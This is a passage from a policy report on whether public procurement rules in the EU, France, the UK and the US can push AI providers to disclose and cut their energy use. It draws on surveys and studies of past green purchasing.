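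Compulsory criteria could also come from the EU's ecodesign regulation, which sets standards for physical products. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, explains that the regulation lets the Commission set minimum green requirements for public purchases of regulated products and of services that use them. In principle, these requirements could apply to a rented chatbot through the servers it runs on, but they would not cover the model itself.

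France has gone furthest in its guidance on AI itself. The ecodesign framework for digital services that its telecoms and media regulators published in 2024 includes questions about algorithms, such as whether the training was proportionate to the service's real use. Officials can use questions from this framework and the French frugal AI document in tenders. Both documents are optional, but from August 2026 a 2021 climate law requires French public buyers to take the environment into account when choosing a supplier, which gives officials a reason to look for such questions.

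The UK has a firmer rule, but it leaves a gap for AI. Companies bidding for central government contracts worth more than £5 million a year must publish a plan to reach net zero emissions by 2050. The plan has to cover the fuel and electricity the company itself uses, and a few supply-chain categories such as business travel and waste. Those categories don't include purchased services, so an AI developer that rents its chips can leave out the emissions from running them.

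### Why buyers struggle to use these powers

The hardest problem is checking what suppliers promise. An independent laboratory can run the standard test on servers that a public body buys, but when a model runs in the provider's data centre, the figure in the bid is the provider's own estimate. The European Commission acknowledges that cloud companies may not be able to commit to a location in advance and may refuse to share confidential details about their sites. It suggests that contracts require regular independent audits, and warns that the buyer will need staff to define and follow them.

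The tax office could also charge suppliers that use more energy than they promised. If bid B wins with its promise of 400 MWh and the supplier then uses 700 MWh, a charge of €200 for each extra MWh would recover the €60,000 premium. The charge works only if someone can measure the energy use, so the tax office would need the audit as well.

A public label would be cheaper to use. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils energy rating scheme for data centres amid rise in emissions* (2026) reports that the draft of the EU's data-centre rating scheme presented it partly as a way to help buyers of digital services. From August 2027 a buyer could give points for an A grade without commissioning an audit, although the grade covers only the building.

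Many buyers lack the staff to do more. Ali and colleagues interviewed 15 people at charities and similar organisations, two of whom said they had no reliable information on AI's energy use and so could not verify vendors' claims. Non-specialists often ended up judging the tools. One organisation struggled to recruit AI engineers, and the interviewees said they could not match private-sector pay. Most public bodies face the same competition for staff.

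The interviews also show that these buyers do turn products down. One rejected ChatGPT because it was not open source, and another preferred Microsoft's Copilot because the organisation's data stayed inside its existing system. Outsiders can easily check both conditions, but not energy use. The evidence is limited, since none of the 15 interviewees worked for a national government. It probably understates the difficulty, because eleven came from environmental organisations, which have more reason than a tax office to care about energy use.

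Price limits the choice further. Some interviewees said the best AI systems cost too much for them, which pushed them towards cheap consumer tools. Providers can also price a public contract far below its cost to win customers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered American federal agencies a year's access to their assistants for $1. Under the tax office's scoring method, if bid A cost €1 instead of €1 million, the weight on energy would have to exceed 70% for bid B to win.

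Nine of the 15 interviewees said they depended heavily on outside AI companies and bought mainly from a few vendors. Some added that donors' purchasing rules kept them from trying others. Governments have more money but face a similar problem. According to the European Commission, three companies from outside the EU hold over 70% of the European cloud market, while European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. If one of these three companies dislikes a reporting clause, it can decline to bid, and the public body may have nobody else to buy from.

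Shared standard clauses would make it easier for buyers to ask AI suppliers for environmental information. The Chancery Lane Project, a network that drafts climate clauses for contracts, reports that researchers want organisations to require environmental disclosure from AI suppliers.

### What green procurement has achieved with other goods

Public bodies have been slow to adopt voluntary green criteria. The EU wanted half of all public tenders to be green by 2010. The Centre for European Policy Studies and the College of Europe surveyed public bodies for the Commission about contracts signed in 2009 and 2010. Only 26% of the most recent contracts included all the core EU criteria, while 55% included at least one. The survey covered ordinary purchases such as paper, cleaning and office computers, for which the criteria are much easier to apply than for AI.

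A green criterion in a tender does not always change what suppliers do. In *Using public procurement to implement environmental policy* (2015), Sofia Lundberg and colleagues studied Swedish public contracts for cleaning services and found at best a weak effect on suppliers' behaviour. Suppliers have no reason to change if they can already meet a criterion or do not believe the buyer will check it.

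Other studies found stronger effects. In *Does green public procurement trigger environmental innovations?*, Bastian Krieger and Vera Zipperer (2022) compared German companies that won public contracts with environmental criteria with similar companies that did not. Winning such a contract raised the probability of introducing a greener product by about 20 percentage points. This effect came from small and medium-sized companies. The researchers found no effect on how companies ran their own production.

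*Government green procurement spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet a green building standard. Private developers in those cities then adopted the standard more often than developers in similar cities without such a policy. More local professionals also trained in the standard, so the cities' spending in effect helped build expertise in the local building trade.

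The closest precedent in computing is President Clinton's 1993 order that US federal agencies buy computers meeting the new Energy Star standard, which required them to switch to a low-power mode when idle. The federal government was then the world's largest buyer of computers, and manufacturers soon made low-power modes a normal feature. Nobody can say how much of this was due to the order, because the label also appealed to other customers. But the conditions were favourable, because the change cost little, anyone could test it, and manufacturers preferred to make one design for everybody.

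An AI provider could lower a government's reported emissions without lowering its own total emissions. It could serve the government's requests from a region with hydroelectric power and move other customers' work to a region that burns gas. To prevent this, a tender would have to reward clean power that the supplier adds, or a more efficient model that it offers to all its customers.

### Are public buyers large enough to matter?

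Public employees' everyday use of AI takes very little electricity. Suppose that 30 million public employees in Europe each sent 20 short requests on each of 220 working days, at 0.3 Wh each. They would use about 40 GWh a year, or 0.02% of the electricity that AI data centres used in 2025. If AI agents did much of their work, and each employee used as much electricity as the heavy coding-agent user Willison describes, the total would be nearly 9 TWh, or around 5%, but few public bodies are close to that level of use.

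Public buyers are also small customers by spending, at least for the largest companies. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together, these contracts are worth at most 0.2% of the more than $400 billion that the largest technology companies spent on capital projects that year. The American government is also unlikely to use its purchasing to promote sustainable AI, because President Trump revoked the federal order on sustainable purchasing in January 2025.

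A big provider will not redesign a model for a customer of that size, but it might publish an energy figure, because measuring costs little and it can give the same figure to every other customer. A buyer that demands figures also avoids paying €500 a tonne for one contract's emissions. The provider could still refuse a single tax office, but it would be much less likely to refuse a group of governments.

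The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would make such a group possible. Once the Commission had an agreement with at least two member states, it could buy cloud and AI services on behalf of public bodies across the EU, and a company that rejected the terms would lose all of those customers at once. The Commission and a committee of the participating governments would decide whether the terms covered energy.

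Smaller suppliers are easier to influence because one government contract can be a large part of their income for the year. This applies to the innovative small and medium-sized companies that would receive at least a quarter of public spending on cloud and AI under the proposal's goal, and to local data-centre operators that host a city's servers. In the German evidence, too, it was the smaller companies that responded to green contracts. However, smaller suppliers together account for only a small share of AI's electricity use.
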